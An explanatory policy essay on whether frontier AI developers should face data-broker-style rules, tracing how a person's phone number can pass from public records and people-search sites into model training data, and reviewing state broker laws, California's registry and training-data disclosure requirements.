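# Should frontier AI developers be regulated like data brokers and credit bureaus?

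## Why are model developers compared with data brokers?

Data aggregators, which include data brokers, credit bureaus and people-search sites, collect information about people and supply it to others, usually for money. Their customers include lenders, advertisers and private individuals. Most of the people in their files never signed up with them. US law has imposed duties on credit bureaus since 1970 and on other aggregators more recently. Credit bureaus must investigate errors, some aggregators must register with a state, and some must delete a person's data on request.

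Like data brokers, frontier AI developers (companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general-purpose models) collect information about people who are not their customers. Much of their training data comes from the public web, which is full of names, addresses and phone numbers, and the finished models sometimes repeat them. In May 2026, Eileen Guo wrote in MIT Technology Review about chatbots that gave out real people's phone numbers. Her article covered research by Yael Eiger, Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva, according to the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026). Gueorguieva also co-wrote *Regulating Data Brokers in the Age of AI* (2026), a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), which argues that brokers and AI developers belong to one data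 ecosystem because the brokers sell to the developers.

### What aggregators collect, and who buys it

A data broker is a business that gathers and sells information the consumer did not give it directly, according to *Personal information and data brokers*, a guide from CalPrivacy, the California agency that runs the state's broker register. Statutory definitions vary by state. The information can include Social Security numbers, precise location, browsing history and health-related data. Much of it comes from companies that people deal with directly, such as shops that pass on purchase histories and streaming services that pass on what their subscribers watch. Brokers also get data from governments. CIPL's *Understanding Data Brokers* (2026), from a think tank at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, lists voter files, county property records, changes of address from the Postal Service, and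 hunting and fishing licences. The buyers include advertisers, employers, landlords, debt collectors and political campaigns.

Brokers also trade with each other. In December 2012 the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, ordered nine of them to hand over information about their business. The FTC (2014) found that seven of the nine had shared data with another company in the group, and that one held 700 billion data elements. The brokers also drew inferences from their data and sorted people into categories. The FTC pointed out that a label like "Biker Enthusiasts" could bring someone a discount on a motorcycle or lead an insurer to treat them as a bad risk. Something like the insurance example has since happened to drivers. As Stanford HAI recounts, it emerged in 2024 that General Motors had sold its customers' driving data to brokers without explicit consent.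 The brokers used it to make risk scores for car insurers, and many owners saw their premiums rise or lost their policies.

Credit bureaus work in a narrower field. According to the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the three large American ones, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, track how people pay their debts, how much credit they have and use, and who has inquired about them. A credit bureau is the best-known kind of consumer reporting agency, the legal term for an organization that assembles information on people for others to use in decisions about credit, jobs, housing or insurance. The CFPB's *List of Consumer Reporting Companies* (2025) also covers many smaller specialists, including firms that screen tenants and firms that help shops spot customers who abuse returns policies. Lenders, employers, landlords, insurers and casinos buy these companies' reports. Outside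 hiring, buyers generally tell people about a damaging report only after turning them down, which is a large part of why accuracy matters so much.

People-search sites are data brokers that serve the general public. A visitor types in a name and gets an age, a phone number or an address. The listings typically come from public or semi-public records, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *FAQ* (2017). Some sites, including those run by the California companies in an FTC lawsuit summarised by the legal news site Mondaq, have sold monthly subscriptions with unlimited background reports. Experian's *What Are People Search Sites?* says people usually look up a new neighbour, a possible roommate, a first date or an old friend, and warns that hackers and identity thieves can use the same pages. In 2020 a lawyer with a grudge used publicly available data to target the federal judge Esther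 Salas, and shot her son dead at the family's home.

### How a model learns from text

A language model is a program that predicts the next word. Duffourc, Gerke and Kollnig, legal scholars who trace personal data through generative AI, begin with the simplest kind, which predicts each word from the one before it, based on how often the two appear together. After "How", it predicts "are", and after "are", perhaps "you". Today's models make the same sort of prediction from much more preceding text, using hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights.

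A model learns from text, images and other material, called its training data. The model predicts each word of a passage in turn, and training adjusts its weights to make the actual next word slightly more probable. After trillions of these adjustments, the weights determine how the model will continue any text it is given. They do not contain copies of the passages in the ordinary sense, and an engineer could not look up a web page in them.

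Developers get much of this text by scraping (copying web pages automatically) or from organisations that have already done so. The best known of these organisations is Common Crawl, a non-profit whose archive was among the sources for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, along with Wikipedia and collections of books. Developers have since become reluctant to name their sources. *Data Privacy and Foundation Models* (King and Saade, 2026) lists as sources public web pages, licensed material such as Reddit's content, the developers' own user data, and data obtained from brokers. In 2026, California's register showed 32 brokers that sell data to developers of generative AI, by Stanford HAI's count. How the developers use this data is largely unknown.

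### One phone number, from a county office to a chatbot

Dolores Pruitt is an invented resident of Fresno, California. Some years ago she applied to the county for a permit to rebuild her porch and wrote her mobile number on the form. The county scanned the form and put it online. At this point the scan is a record in the everyday sense, a file with her name on it that a clerk can find and, if the rules allow, take down or black out.

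A people-search site then collects the scan, or buys its contents from a company that compiles public records. Software reads the number from the image, and the site adds it to a database record with her address and voter registration, which it displays on a page under her name. She can ask the site to delete the record, but the site might refuse because California's deletion rule exempts public records.

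Next, a web crawler copies the page into an archive of billions of others. A text search for the phone number would find the page, even though nobody has filed it under "Pruitt". A frontier developer downloads the archive, filters out what it judges to be junk, and keeps the rest as training data. The filter may remove phone numbers. If it misses hers, the developer has the number in readable form and may keep it for as long as it keeps the training set.

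The records of Dolores Pruitt's phone number end when training begins. Training on the number changes a great many weights by tiny amounts, and the model also uses those weights for recipes, case law and computer code. King and Saade write that it is difficult to examine any single data point and interpret its effect on a model's weights. When somebody later asks a chatbot for her number and gets it, the chat log becomes a new record. The developer may then train on that log. King and Saade report that six large US developers all train on customers' chats unless the customer opts out, where an opt-out exists.

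| Stage | Who holds the number | In what form | Could someone find her entry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned permit | The county | Image file | Yes, by name or permit |
| People-search page | The site | Row in a database | Yes, by name, phone or address |
| Web crawl | The archive | Text of one page among billions | Yes, by text search |
| Training set | The developer | Text, unless a filter removed it | Yes, by text search |
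| Trained model | The developer | Influence spread over the weights | No entry exists |
| Chatbot's answer | The user and the developer | Text in a chat log | Yes |

### Recall and retrieval

A chatbot can produce a correct phone number in two ways. One is to recall it from the model's weights. After the words "Dolores Pruitt's phone number is", the model assigns a probability to each possible continuation. The Fresno area code is easy to guess, which leaves seven digits. A model that had learned nothing about her and chose each digit at random would get all seven right about once in ten million tries. If training had raised the probability of the right digit to 90% at every step, the model would produce the whole number about 48% of the time (0.9⁷). This ability to reproduce specific training data from the weights alone is called memorisation.

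King and Saade report that models are more likely to memorise uncommon data and data that comes late in training. The second finding is a problem for companies that train a finished model further on their own files, because that training comes last. Models can also produce personal details they haven't memorised, for example by inferring someone's birthplace from other facts or by guessing. A guessed phone number has the right area code and looks as convincing as a real one, but it may belong to a stranger.

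The other way is retrieval. Many chatbots can search the web or open files while they answer. If a user asks for Pruitt's number, the chatbot sends a query to a search engine, receives the people-search page, and adds its text to the model's input alongside the question. The model can then copy the number from that text, even if its weights contain nothing about her.

A retrieved number and a memorised one may look the same on the screen, unless the chatbot shows a link. If the people-search site takes Pruitt's page down, the chatbot can no longer retrieve her number from it once the search engine's stored copies expire, but a model that has memorised the number can still recite it. Changing the weights to remove the number would stop the recitation but leave the page as easy to find as before. A leaked number alone is therefore not enough to tell which remedy would have prevented the leak.

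### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

Pruitt never dealt with the people-search site, and she may never have dealt with the developer either. Both took her number from public sources, and the developer may have taken it from the site. Duffourc and colleagues note that the data compiled and sold by look-up services can be a valuable source of personal data for generative AI. Both businesses can also infer information they did not collect. Brokers infer income or health from purchases, and King and Saade warn that models may work out who wrote a pseudonymous post.

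Model developers and data brokers both use personal data in ways that the people concerned cannot see. In 2014 the FTC's chairwoman, Edith Ramirez, said that many consumers did not know data brokers existed. Far more people have heard of chatbots, but few can tell whether their own words or pictures helped to train one. King and Saade give the example of MegaFace, a database of more than four million facial images that University of Washington researchers built partly from old photographs on Flickr. In 2019 New York Times reporters traced pictures of children in MegaFace to the people who had posted them, many of them the children's parents, and none had known that the pictures were in the database.

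The most obvious difference between a model and a data broker's database is that the model has no separate record for each person. California's central deletion system, DROP, depends on such records. According to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026), the system scrambles a person's email address or phone number into a code, and each broker scrambles the identifiers in its own records by the same method. When two codes match, the broker knows whose record to delete. Trained weights contain no records to match against the code. But this applies only to the model. Its developer also holds training sets, chat logs and the pages a chatbot retrieves, which are all ordinary text.

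Another difference is that developers sell access to a system that answers questions, rather than files on individuals or lists like those marketing brokers provide. This contrast is weaker with people-search sites, some of which also charge a monthly fee for unlimited queries.

A developer's product also has many uses. Unlike a people-search site, which would have nothing to sell without personal data, a chatbot would translate and write code just as well without private people's phone numbers. Developers would therefore lose little by keeping such data out, which makes it easier to demand that they do so. But sweeping remedies are also harder to defend, because an order to withdraw a whole model over one person's number would affect millions of people who use it for something else.

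So the comparison is strong for what developers collect and for what their chatbots look up, and weakest for the weights.

Lawmakers have tried four main tools on aggregators. Registration puts a company's name and some of its practices on a public list. Deletion rights let people have their data removed, and through DROP one request now reaches more than 650 brokers. Accuracy and dispute duties, which the Fair Credit Reporting Act places on consumer reporting agencies, let people see their reports and require the agency to investigate disputed entries for free. Limits on disclosure restrict who may receive information, or for what purpose. A 2024 federal law, for example, forbids brokers to pass Americans' sensitive data to foreign adversaries. Each tool needs to be judged on whether it worked on aggregators, whose files have a row for each person, and on whether anyone can carry it out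 on a model.

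## Does a frontier developer already count as a data broker?

If a frontier developer already met the legal definition of a data broker, much of the argument about new rules would be irrelevant. In California, the company would have to register every year and act on deletion requests sent through DROP. But seven states now have broker laws, and their definitions differ, so a company can be a broker in one state and not in another. Training a model on scraped text probably does not make a developer a broker in most of these states. It is less clear, at least in California, whether a chatbot's answers about private people do.

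### What the words cover

DROP exists because of California's Delete Act of 2023. CalPrivacy's *Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP)*, the agency's page for brokers, defines a data broker as a business that knowingly collects people's personal information and sells it to third parties without a direct relationship with those people. Most of these terms come from the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), the state's general privacy law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 435* (2025), a failed attempt to amend the CCPA, reprints that law's definitions.

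A frontier developer easily meets the definition of collecting, which includes buying, gathering, receiving and accessing information by any means. It collects when it scrapes a page for training and again when its chatbot opens one to answer a question. It also easily passes the revenue threshold for a "business", roughly $25 million a year. Some of its suppliers fall outside the law. CalPrivacy's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) gives government bodies and many non-profits as examples. The law therefore doesn't cover the county that scanned Dolores Pruitt's permit, and it probably doesn't cover a non-profit crawler like Common Crawl.

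"Knowingly" is harder, and neither the CCPA's list of definitions nor the broker regulations explain it. Developers know in general that their training data contains personal information. King, Klyman and colleagues found in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) that OpenAI and Meta state in their policies that web data may include it, and that Anthropic tells users it trains its models not to repeat personal data "incidentally captured" in training. But no developer knows that it holds Pruitt's number in particular, whereas a people-search site with a page under her name can hardly deny knowing. If general knowledge is enough, every company that trains on the open web satisfies this element. If the company must know whose information it has, a developer might satisfy it only when its chatbot looks somebody up by name.

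### When does a company have a direct relationship with someone?

The states differ most on this point. *The Boundaries of Data Brokerage* (Francis, 2026) compares the seven state laws for the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies privacy policy. In 2026, Connecticut and New Jersey passed their first broker laws, and Vermont rewrote its definition of a broker.

Suppose that Pruitt once opened a chatbot account and used it twice, for recipes. Oregon's law exempts a business that collects information about its past or present users, so it would exempt the developer here, even though Pruitt's phone number came from somewhere else. Connecticut exempts a business that has or had a contract with the person. Francis points out that with exemptions this broad, clicking "accept" on some terms of service could legitimise data collection in a quite different setting. The exemptions leave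 a large gap in coverage of chatbot developers, since ChatGPT alone had 700 million users by August 2025.

In California, Pruitt's account would keep the developer from counting as a data broker only for what she typed into the chatbot. Under CalPrivacy's *Data Broker Registration and Accessible Deletion Mechanism* (2026), the regulations in force since January, a person has a direct relationship with a business only if she intentionally dealt with it to use, buy or find out about its products. Even then, the business is a broker for any information it sells about her that it collected outside those dealings. Vermont will apply nearly the same wording from January 2027.

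While CalPrivacy was drafting California's version, some businesses objected that nearly every company in the state would have to register, and others that a person's intentions are too subjective a basis for a legal duty. The agency replied in *FSOR Appendix A* that without this version, any fleeting contact with a customer would let a company broker that customer's data forever. That seems right to me as policy for a company with hundreds of millions of accounts, although the Oregon rule is certainly easier to apply.

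Texas has no such relationship test. Its definition covers any business that collects, processes or transfers personal data it did not get directly from the person, even if it never sells the data. This is the widest wording of the seven, though revenue and processing thresholds narrow it. If a crawler copies Pruitt's blog, the developer has arguably collected the text directly from her, which would put that text outside the Texas definition. That argument would fail in California because she never meant to deal with the developer. CalPrivacy tightened its wording partly to address collection that people don't notice, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Think You're Not a Data Broker?* The agency's examples were cookies and tracking pixels.

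New Jersey exempts past and present users much as Oregon does, but it also requires "data collectors" to register. These are businesses that have a direct relationship with people and sell or license those people's data to a broker. A developer that sold its users' chats to a broker would have to register. If New Jersey treated a developer as a broker, a web forum that licensed its members' posts to that developer would also have to register, unless the posts counted as public information. Fees run from $5,000 to $1.5 million a year, depending on how many people's data the company sells.

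| State | When do a person's dealings with the company take her data outside the law? | Does the company have to sell or license data? |
|---|---|---|
| California | Only for data from an interaction she intended | Yes, sell |
| Vermont (from 2027) | Only for data from an interaction she intended | Yes, and not just incidentally |
| Oregon | If she is or was a customer, subscriber or user | Yes |
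| Connecticut | If she has or had a contract with the company | Yes |
| New Jersey | If she is or was a customer, subscriber or user | Yes |
| Texas | Only for data collected directly from her | No |
| Nevada | If she has a direct relationship with the company | Yes, as its primary business |

### Training on other people's text

In California, a developer that scrapes the web and keeps the data for training is not a data broker, because it has not sold the data. CalPrivacy wrote in its replies to comments that a company that buys data to add to its own is also outside the Delete Act, as long as it does not resell that data. So a developer that only trains on data bought from a registered broker does not have to register itself.

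Oregon's and Connecticut's laws are also harder to apply to a developer, because they cover names, addresses and similar details only if a company has categorised or organised them for sale or licensing. A developer sorts its training text by source, language or quality, and has no reason to sort it by person.

Texas's definition doesn't require a sale, so scraping fits it much better. In a case against the insurer Allstate and its data subsidiary Arity, the state's lawyers alleged that Arity had to register because it earned revenue from processing and transferring data that it had not collected directly from drivers. A developer also earns revenue from a product made by processing other people's data. But Texas, like the other states, excludes publicly available information, which probably includes most of what a crawler collects.

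California's version of this exclusion can apply broadly. Pruitt's porch permit is a government record, so it is public if the government lawfully made it available. Her number is public if she put it on an open web page herself, or if she gave it to a friend without restricting who could see it and the friend posted it. Information is also public if a business reasonably believes it came lawfully from "widely distributed media". The CCPA separately excludes truthful, lawfully obtained information on matters of public concern.

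That leaves little of the open web. Hacked records are still personal information, and King and colleagues note that scraped datasets can include material from data breaches. Posts that someone copied out of a closed group should also stay protected. People-search pages are harder to classify. A site's copy of the permit is arguably still a government record, but neither Pruitt nor the government ever published an estimate of her income based on her shopping. The site might count as "widely distributed media", a phrase the CCPA does not define.

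Senate Bill 435 would have narrowed the exclusion by removing the rule about friends' posts and by no longer letting companies rely on a reasonable belief that information was lawfully public. A committee shelved the bill in August 2026. Any future attempt will have to account for the First Amendment, because companies may challenge limits on sharing public information as limits on speech, as Francis warns.

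The exclusion has one important gap, inferences drawn from public records. Background Alert, a data broker, sold access to public records, and its reports listed people who "may somehow be associated with" the person searched for. According to CalPrivacy's *Stipulated Final Order*, the company had to infer those associations from patterns in the records, and an inference that goes into a profile of someone is itself personal information. Background Alert agreed to the order, so no court has tested this reasoning. Under a similar rule in Connecticut's statute, profiles that a company compiles by combining government records do not count as public.

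### Is an answer a sale?

Suppose a paying subscriber asks a chatbot for Pruitt's phone number and gets it. Under the CCPA, selling includes disclosing information or making it available to a third party in return for money or anything else of value. The subscriber is a third party in relation to Pruitt, and has paid. Someone using a free version hasn't paid, but may have given the developer chats to train on, which are valuable to it.

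A developer could argue that its subscription pays for a general assistant and costs the same whether or not anyone asks about Pruitt. CalPrivacy rejected a similar defence from ROR Partners, a marketing firm that built profiles of consumers and gave its clients access to audiences such as frequent gym-goers as part of a wider advertising service. In the passage that Morrison Foerster quotes, the agency wrote that "a sale is a sale", even if the personal information comes inside a larger package. But ROR's clients were paying for a service that depended on personal information, and most chatbot subscribers are not. Treating every answer with a name in it as a sale would go a step further than CalPrivacy did.

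A developer might also invoke an exception in the CCPA, under which a business does not sell information when "a consumer" directs it to disclose that information. The subscriber is a consumer and did direct the disclosure, but reading the exception this way would exempt every people-search site whose customers type in a name. The exception makes more sense if the consumer is the person whose information it is, as Vermont's law makes explicit.

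So the sale element is open to argument, and the exclusion for public information will decide many of these cases. If the chatbot retrieves the county's permit and gives the number, it has passed on a public record. If someone asks what sort of person Pruitt is, and the chatbot combines the permit, her voter registration and some old forum posts into a guess about her income and politics, it has made the kind of inference that got Background Alert into trouble. A detail the chatbot invents can hardly be public information, since nobody published it, but it is just as hard to say that the developer collected it.

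California's regulator could therefore make a reasonable case against a developer whose chatbot profiles private people on request. The case would be much weaker in Vermont, even though the relationship test there is nearly identical. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to data brokers and personal information* (2026) excludes sales that are "merely incidental to the business", and its definition of a sale leaves out disclosure of publicly available information.

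### API access and licensed datasets

Developers also sell access to their models through an API, a connection that lets another company's software send questions and receive answers. The payment is easier to tie to the answers than with a chatbot, but the analysis is otherwise much the same. The customer may be more likely than the developer to count as a data broker. A company that used the API to build a tool for looking people up would be collecting and selling personal information, and could not call this incidental.

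Vermont's law also covers licensing, which it defines as granting access to data in exchange for something of value. An API customer gets access to a model, which is access to data about people only if the model's weights hold such data. The federal law that forbids brokers to supply data to foreign adversaries also covers a company that "provides access to" data it did not collect directly from the people concerned. But that law applies only to sensitive data and to recipients in, or controlled by, China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

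A developer that licensed a dataset of web text or conversations to another company would clearly be selling it. CalPrivacy (2026) took action against LocateSmarter, which had obtained personal information partly through licensing agreements and made it available to customers before registering as a data broker. The information included Social Security numbers and inferences such as whether someone was "litigious". A developer's dataset would probably contain far more public text, so the exclusion for public information would again matter most. If the dataset contained conversations, California's broker rules would not apply to what users wrote about themselves, because the developer got that information through a direct relationship with them. But the developer would be a broker if it knowingly sold what users wrote about people with whom it had no direct relationship.

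### Developers on the register

California leaves each company to decide whether it is a broker and, if so, to register in January. CalPrivacy's instructions mention developers of generative AI only as recipients of data, whom brokers must disclose. Developers likewise appear in the register as customers of the brokers that Stanford HAI counted. None of the companies in the California orders described here builds frontier models. Finding a developer's name on the register would not settle much, because each legal entity registers separately. A company like Google or Amazon could have an entity there because of its advertising business, and that would not show how the agency regards a chatbot.

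### What developers take from their own users

Data broker laws cover information about people with whom a business has no direct relationship, so they miss one of the most personal sources of training data, the conversations people have with chatbots. California's Delete Act does not cover information that a business collects from a person who intended to interact with it, even if the business sells that information. The CCPA still gives users rights over their information, including the rights to see, correct and delete it, but does not require a developer to get their consent before training on it.

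King and colleagues studied what Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI tell their users about this. They started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed its links, and opened an account with each chatbot to find documents that appeared only there, which gave them 28 documents in total. They then labelled passages by hand, using categories from the CCPA, a few from European law, and new ones for topics such as training data. A second team member checked each person's labels. The study covers what the companies disclose, which may not be everything they do.

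The researchers concluded that all six developers appeared to train on users' chats by default. The evidence for Amazon was thinner because its privacy policy did not mention AI training, so they relied on a notice in the chatbot. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely. Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and other identifying details from chats before training. Four of the six appeared to include children's chats. Business customers' data was generally left out of training unless they opted in.

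The policies changed while the researchers were reading them. Anthropic had trained on chats only if users opted in, but in August 2025 it announced that it would train on them by default and let users opt out. It would keep chats for five years if users did not opt out and for 30 days if they did. King and Saade found the same default in 2026.

Chats also contain information about people who are not in the conversation. Pruitt's neighbour might paste a quarrel about the porch into a chatbot, including Pruitt's phone number, and the developer may then train on it. Pruitt cannot use the CCPA to have the number deleted, because CalPrivacy reads that right as covering only information that a business collected from the person herself. The Delete Act is supposed to fill this gap, but it applies only to companies that sell the information, so it doesn't help Pruitt if the developer keeps the chat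 for its own training.

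## Have public registers worked, and what would one for model developers add?

Public registers have made data brokers easier to find but have revealed much less about what the brokers do. By August 2025, only 9% of California's registered brokers had published all the figures the law requires. Developers of generative AI now have to publish summaries of their training data, and the first summaries also contain little detail.

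### What brokers file, and who can read it

All but one of the seven states with broker laws, Nevada, make brokers register every year. A broker gives its legal name and contact details and pays a fee, which Francis puts at $100 to $6,000 outside New Jersey. New Jersey's law took effect in June 2026, but regulators then gave companies until spring to register and pay, according to Law360's *NJ Delays Registry Aspect Of Newly Enacted Data Broker Law*.

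California also asks brokers whether they collect information on immigration status, union membership, sexual orientation, precise location, reproductive health and several other sensitive categories. The form has a single question for names, dates of birth, ZIP codes, email addresses and phone numbers, so Dolores Pruitt could learn that a broker collects at least one of these, but not whether it collects phone numbers.

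California brokers must also count five kinds of requests from the public: to delete data, to see what a broker collects, to see what it sells and to whom, to stop the selling, and to limit the use of sensitive information. For each kind, the broker reports how many requests it received, how many it granted or refused, and how long it took to respond. It must send these figures to the state when it registers and post them on its website by July 1.

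CalPrivacy's *California Data Broker Registry* (2026) lets anyone filter brokers by the data they collect and the kinds of buyer they supply, or download all the brokers' answers as a file. Texas shows its whole list at once. Oregon requires visitors to go through several steps and enter search criteria before they see any names, so its registry is of little use to people who don't know what brokers are called.

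### Brokers that don't register

Unregistered brokers are hard to find because the obvious place to look for a broker is the register. In 2025, EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group) and Privacy Rights Clearinghouse looked for them by comparing the states' registers. Their combined database had more than 750 brokers, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Why Are Hundreds of Data Brokers not Registering with States?* The article *Many data brokers are failing to register with state consumer protection agencies* reports that, of the companies that had registered in at least one state, 291 were missing from California's register, 475 from Oregon's and 524 from Texas's.

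Some of these companies were probably obeying the law. A business that sells information about its former customers may be a broker in California and exempt in Oregon, and Texas leaves out smaller companies. California registration also covers the previous year's activity, so a new broker doesn't appear until the following January. But the comparison would miss any broker that hadn't registered in any state. The counts give regulators a list of companies to question, but they don't measure how many brokers broke the law.

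A registered company can also be hard to recognise. CalPrivacy warned in December 2025 that some brokers were using trade names or websites that did not appear on their registrations. *Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026), the study behind Stanford HAI's brief, found pairs of brokers with nearly identical privacy policies, though neither policy mentioned the other broker. Some pairs shared contact details or request figures. Someone who sends a deletion request to one broker has no way of knowing she should also write to the other.

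California's register has still grown. It had 522 brokers when Gueorguieva and colleagues studied it in 2025, and 581 by June 2026. CalPrivacy's *Privacy Momentum Builds* (2026) describes that as the highest number since the register began in 2020. Brokers that don't register can be fined $200 a day. Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers* reports that a Virginia company agreed in September 2026 to pay $36,400 for registering late.

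### Brokers that file wrong answers

A broker can also register on time but give false information. In a September 2026 advisory, *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information*, CalPrivacy's enforcement staff said they had seen brokers do this. The statute sets a fine for each day that a broker "fails to register as required by this section". The staff read "as required" to mean that the answers must be correct, so under their reading a broker owes $200 for every day a wrong answer stays up, even if it was an honest mistake. One wrong answer left up for a year would cost $73,000.

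An advisory does not itself change the law, and this one does not include the number of false filings the agency found. Gueorguieva and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They compared the 2024 request counts that brokers had posted on their websites with those in the 2026 register, which should have been the same. Of the 457 brokers they could match, only 27 had identical figures in both sources, and 77 had reported lower numbers to the state than to the public.

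When two counts of the same requests differ, at least one must be wrong or incomplete, but the comparison doesn't show which. Some mismatches may have innocent causes. For instance, a broker is allowed to include requests from outside California and could have done so in one place but not the other. For 43.5% of the matched brokers, the problem was that the register had a figure the researchers had not found on the broker's website.

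Nobody outside the company routinely checks these answers. From 2028, California brokers must undergo an independent audit every three years and give CalPrivacy the results on request.

### Figures that nobody can use

When California's attorney general first proposed publishing request counts, the stated hope was that academics, consumer advocates and business groups would analyse the data and identify companies that were systematically denying requests. Gueorguieva and colleagues tried to do this and found it difficult.

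They visited the websites of all 522 registered brokers in June 2025, shortly before the deadline for posting the previous year's figures, and again 45 days after it. On each site they read the privacy policy and noted which of the five kinds of request the broker had reported. They first tried to automate this with web scraping and language models, but the policies varied too much in format, so they did it by hand.

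After the deadline, 9.2% of the brokers met all the requirements, and 45% reported nothing. The authors admit some readers may find this test strict, because a broker failed if it left out any one of the five kinds of request. But the results for single items were not good either. About 53% of brokers reported how many deletion requests they had received, and 36% reported requests to limit the use of sensitive data. Reporting had improved significantly since June, so a few brokers may have been late.

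The figures that brokers did post were often impossible to interpret. In 44% of cases the year was wrong or the researchers could not verify it. Another 15% of brokers gave the number of requests without saying how many they had granted, and for 7% the requests granted and refused did not add up to the total. In most policies (69%), brokers didn't specify whether the requests came from Californians or from everyone.

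The totals ranged from zero to 29,627,364, with a median of 3,268. A broker might receive many requests because it holds data on many people, because its request form is easy to use, or because a paid service sends it requests in bulk. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in income, staff numbers or types of data between brokers with many requests and those with few.

The state's own register should have been a better source, but the agency's system recorded a zero whenever a broker left a box empty. Suppose one broker received 1,000 deletion requests, another received none, and a third didn't answer. The average for the two that answered is 500, but a reader of the register would calculate 333 and wrongly conclude that the third broker had received no requests. The register was also a year behind the websites, since its 2025 edition contained figures for 2023 while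 the websites were supposed to show figures for 2024.

Gueorguieva and colleagues blame much of this on incentives. California can fine a broker for not registering or for deleting data late, but not for failing to post its request figures. They recommend penalties for this too, and a common machine-readable format so that collecting the figures no longer requires reading 522 privacy policies.

Even so, they could calculate a compliance rate only because the register showed which companies had to comply. They contrast this with New York City's Local Law 144, which requires independent audits of software used in hiring. There is no list of the employers that law covers, so when an employer hasn't posted an audit, outsiders can't tell whether it broke the law or isn't covered by it. Earlier researchers named this problem "null compliance".

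### Brokers that sell to AI developers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 361* (2025), approved that October, added the part of the register most relevant to AI. Brokers must now say whether, in the past year, they sold personal information to, or shared it with, a foreign adversary, the federal government, a state government, law enforcement or a developer of generative AI. The first answers were due in January 2026 and covered 2025. In March the state published them for more than 500 brokers, including General Motors, T-Mobile and LexisNexis, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Reveals Brokers Selling Data to AI Firms and Overseas* (2026).

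Stanford HAI counted 32 brokers selling to AI developers, about one in eighteen of those on the register in June. Before SB 361, nobody outside the industry could have named them from a public source. Yes-or-no answers can be useful without further detail. The privacy group EPIC searched the same register for brokers that dealt with foreign adversaries and published their names in *The 33 Data Brokers Selling US Data to Foreign Actors*. A journalist or regulator could likewise use the 32 names as a list of companies to question.

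But a yes doesn't identify the buyer, the data or the purpose. The law defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies a generative AI system, according to Mobile ID World's *California Expands Data Broker Disclosure Requirements with New Privacy Law SB 361*. That includes frontier developers and many smaller companies. What the buyer does with the data apparently makes no difference, so a broker that sold Google a mailing list for an advertising campaign would have to answer yes, just like one that sold a million private messages for training.

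An example in CalPrivacy's advisory shows how uncertain this can be for the broker. A hypothetical startup that is "designing the fastest chatbot on the market" buys the names and contact details of people who have been near certain shops, for use in a retail tool. CalPrivacy asks whether the startup qualifies as a developer of generative AI and leaves the reader to answer. Under the definition above, it almost certainly does if the chatbot generates its replies. But the broker can know this only if it has asked what its customer makes.

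A "no" can also mislead, because brokers sell to each other. If data reaches a developer through a second broker, only the second broker has to answer yes. The register also doesn't cover data that developers collect themselves. If a crawler copied Pruitt's number from a people-search page, the site can truthfully say that it sold nothing to AI companies. The figure of 32 therefore doesn't measure how much personal data goes into training, and it isn't a reliable minimum either, because some of the 32 may have sold data for other uses.

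### What California makes developers publish

Since January 2026, California has also required disclosure from AI developers. Assembly Bill 2013, passed in 2024, applies to anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use in the state, whatever the company's size. It covers systems released since the start of 2022. The developer must post on its own website a "high-level summary" of its training data that covers 12 topics. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the topics, which include the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, when the developer collected them, whether it bought or licensed any, and whether they contain personal information.

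The law doesn't define "high-level", as the law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025). It also has no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to sue under its general law against unfair competition. The state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor and enforce the requirement.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published their documents by the January deadline, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) describes OpenAI's as a short text that touches on each of the 12 topics and Anthropic's as more structured. OpenAI groups the data for all its systems together as public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data (text or images that a model generated). It dates the start of collection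 to around 2018. xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, also names broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) observes that the OpenAI and Anthropic filings stay close to the statute's wording and avoid details about particular datasets.

These first filings may influence later ones for a long time. Goodwin reports that many other developers appeared to be waiting to see what the large companies would do, and expects them to take the same approach.

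The summaries are particularly unhelpful about personal data. "Public material" could include Pruitt's porch permit, the people-search page, both or neither. A developer has to say whether its datasets include personal information, but not what kind, how many people it concerns or which sites it came from. The developer could even have grounds for answering no about much of the web, because AB 2013 uses the CCPA's definition of personal information, which excludes most publicly available information. Even a yes would add little to what OpenAI and Meta already disclose in their privacy policies.

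Readers also cannot connect the summaries to the broker register. A broker reports that it sold data to a developer of generative AI, and OpenAI reports that it got data from partners, but neither has to name the other.

### xAI's challenge

xAI, which is now called SpaceXAI, sued California's attorney general a few days before AB 2013 took effect. Its main argument is that the law forces it to speak, contrary to the First Amendment. It also argues that the law is too vague to follow and takes its trade secrets without compensation. In Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company is quoted as calling the statute a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". Even a partial list of sources, it says, could show rivals what data to collect.

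CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page from an advocacy group that supports the law, objects that xAI is claiming personal data it obtained from others as its own secret. The objection has some force, but a company's choice of sources can be a legitimate secret even if the company has no special claim to their contents. California responds more practically that the law requires only general descriptions and that xAI has not identified one specific secret it would have to reveal.

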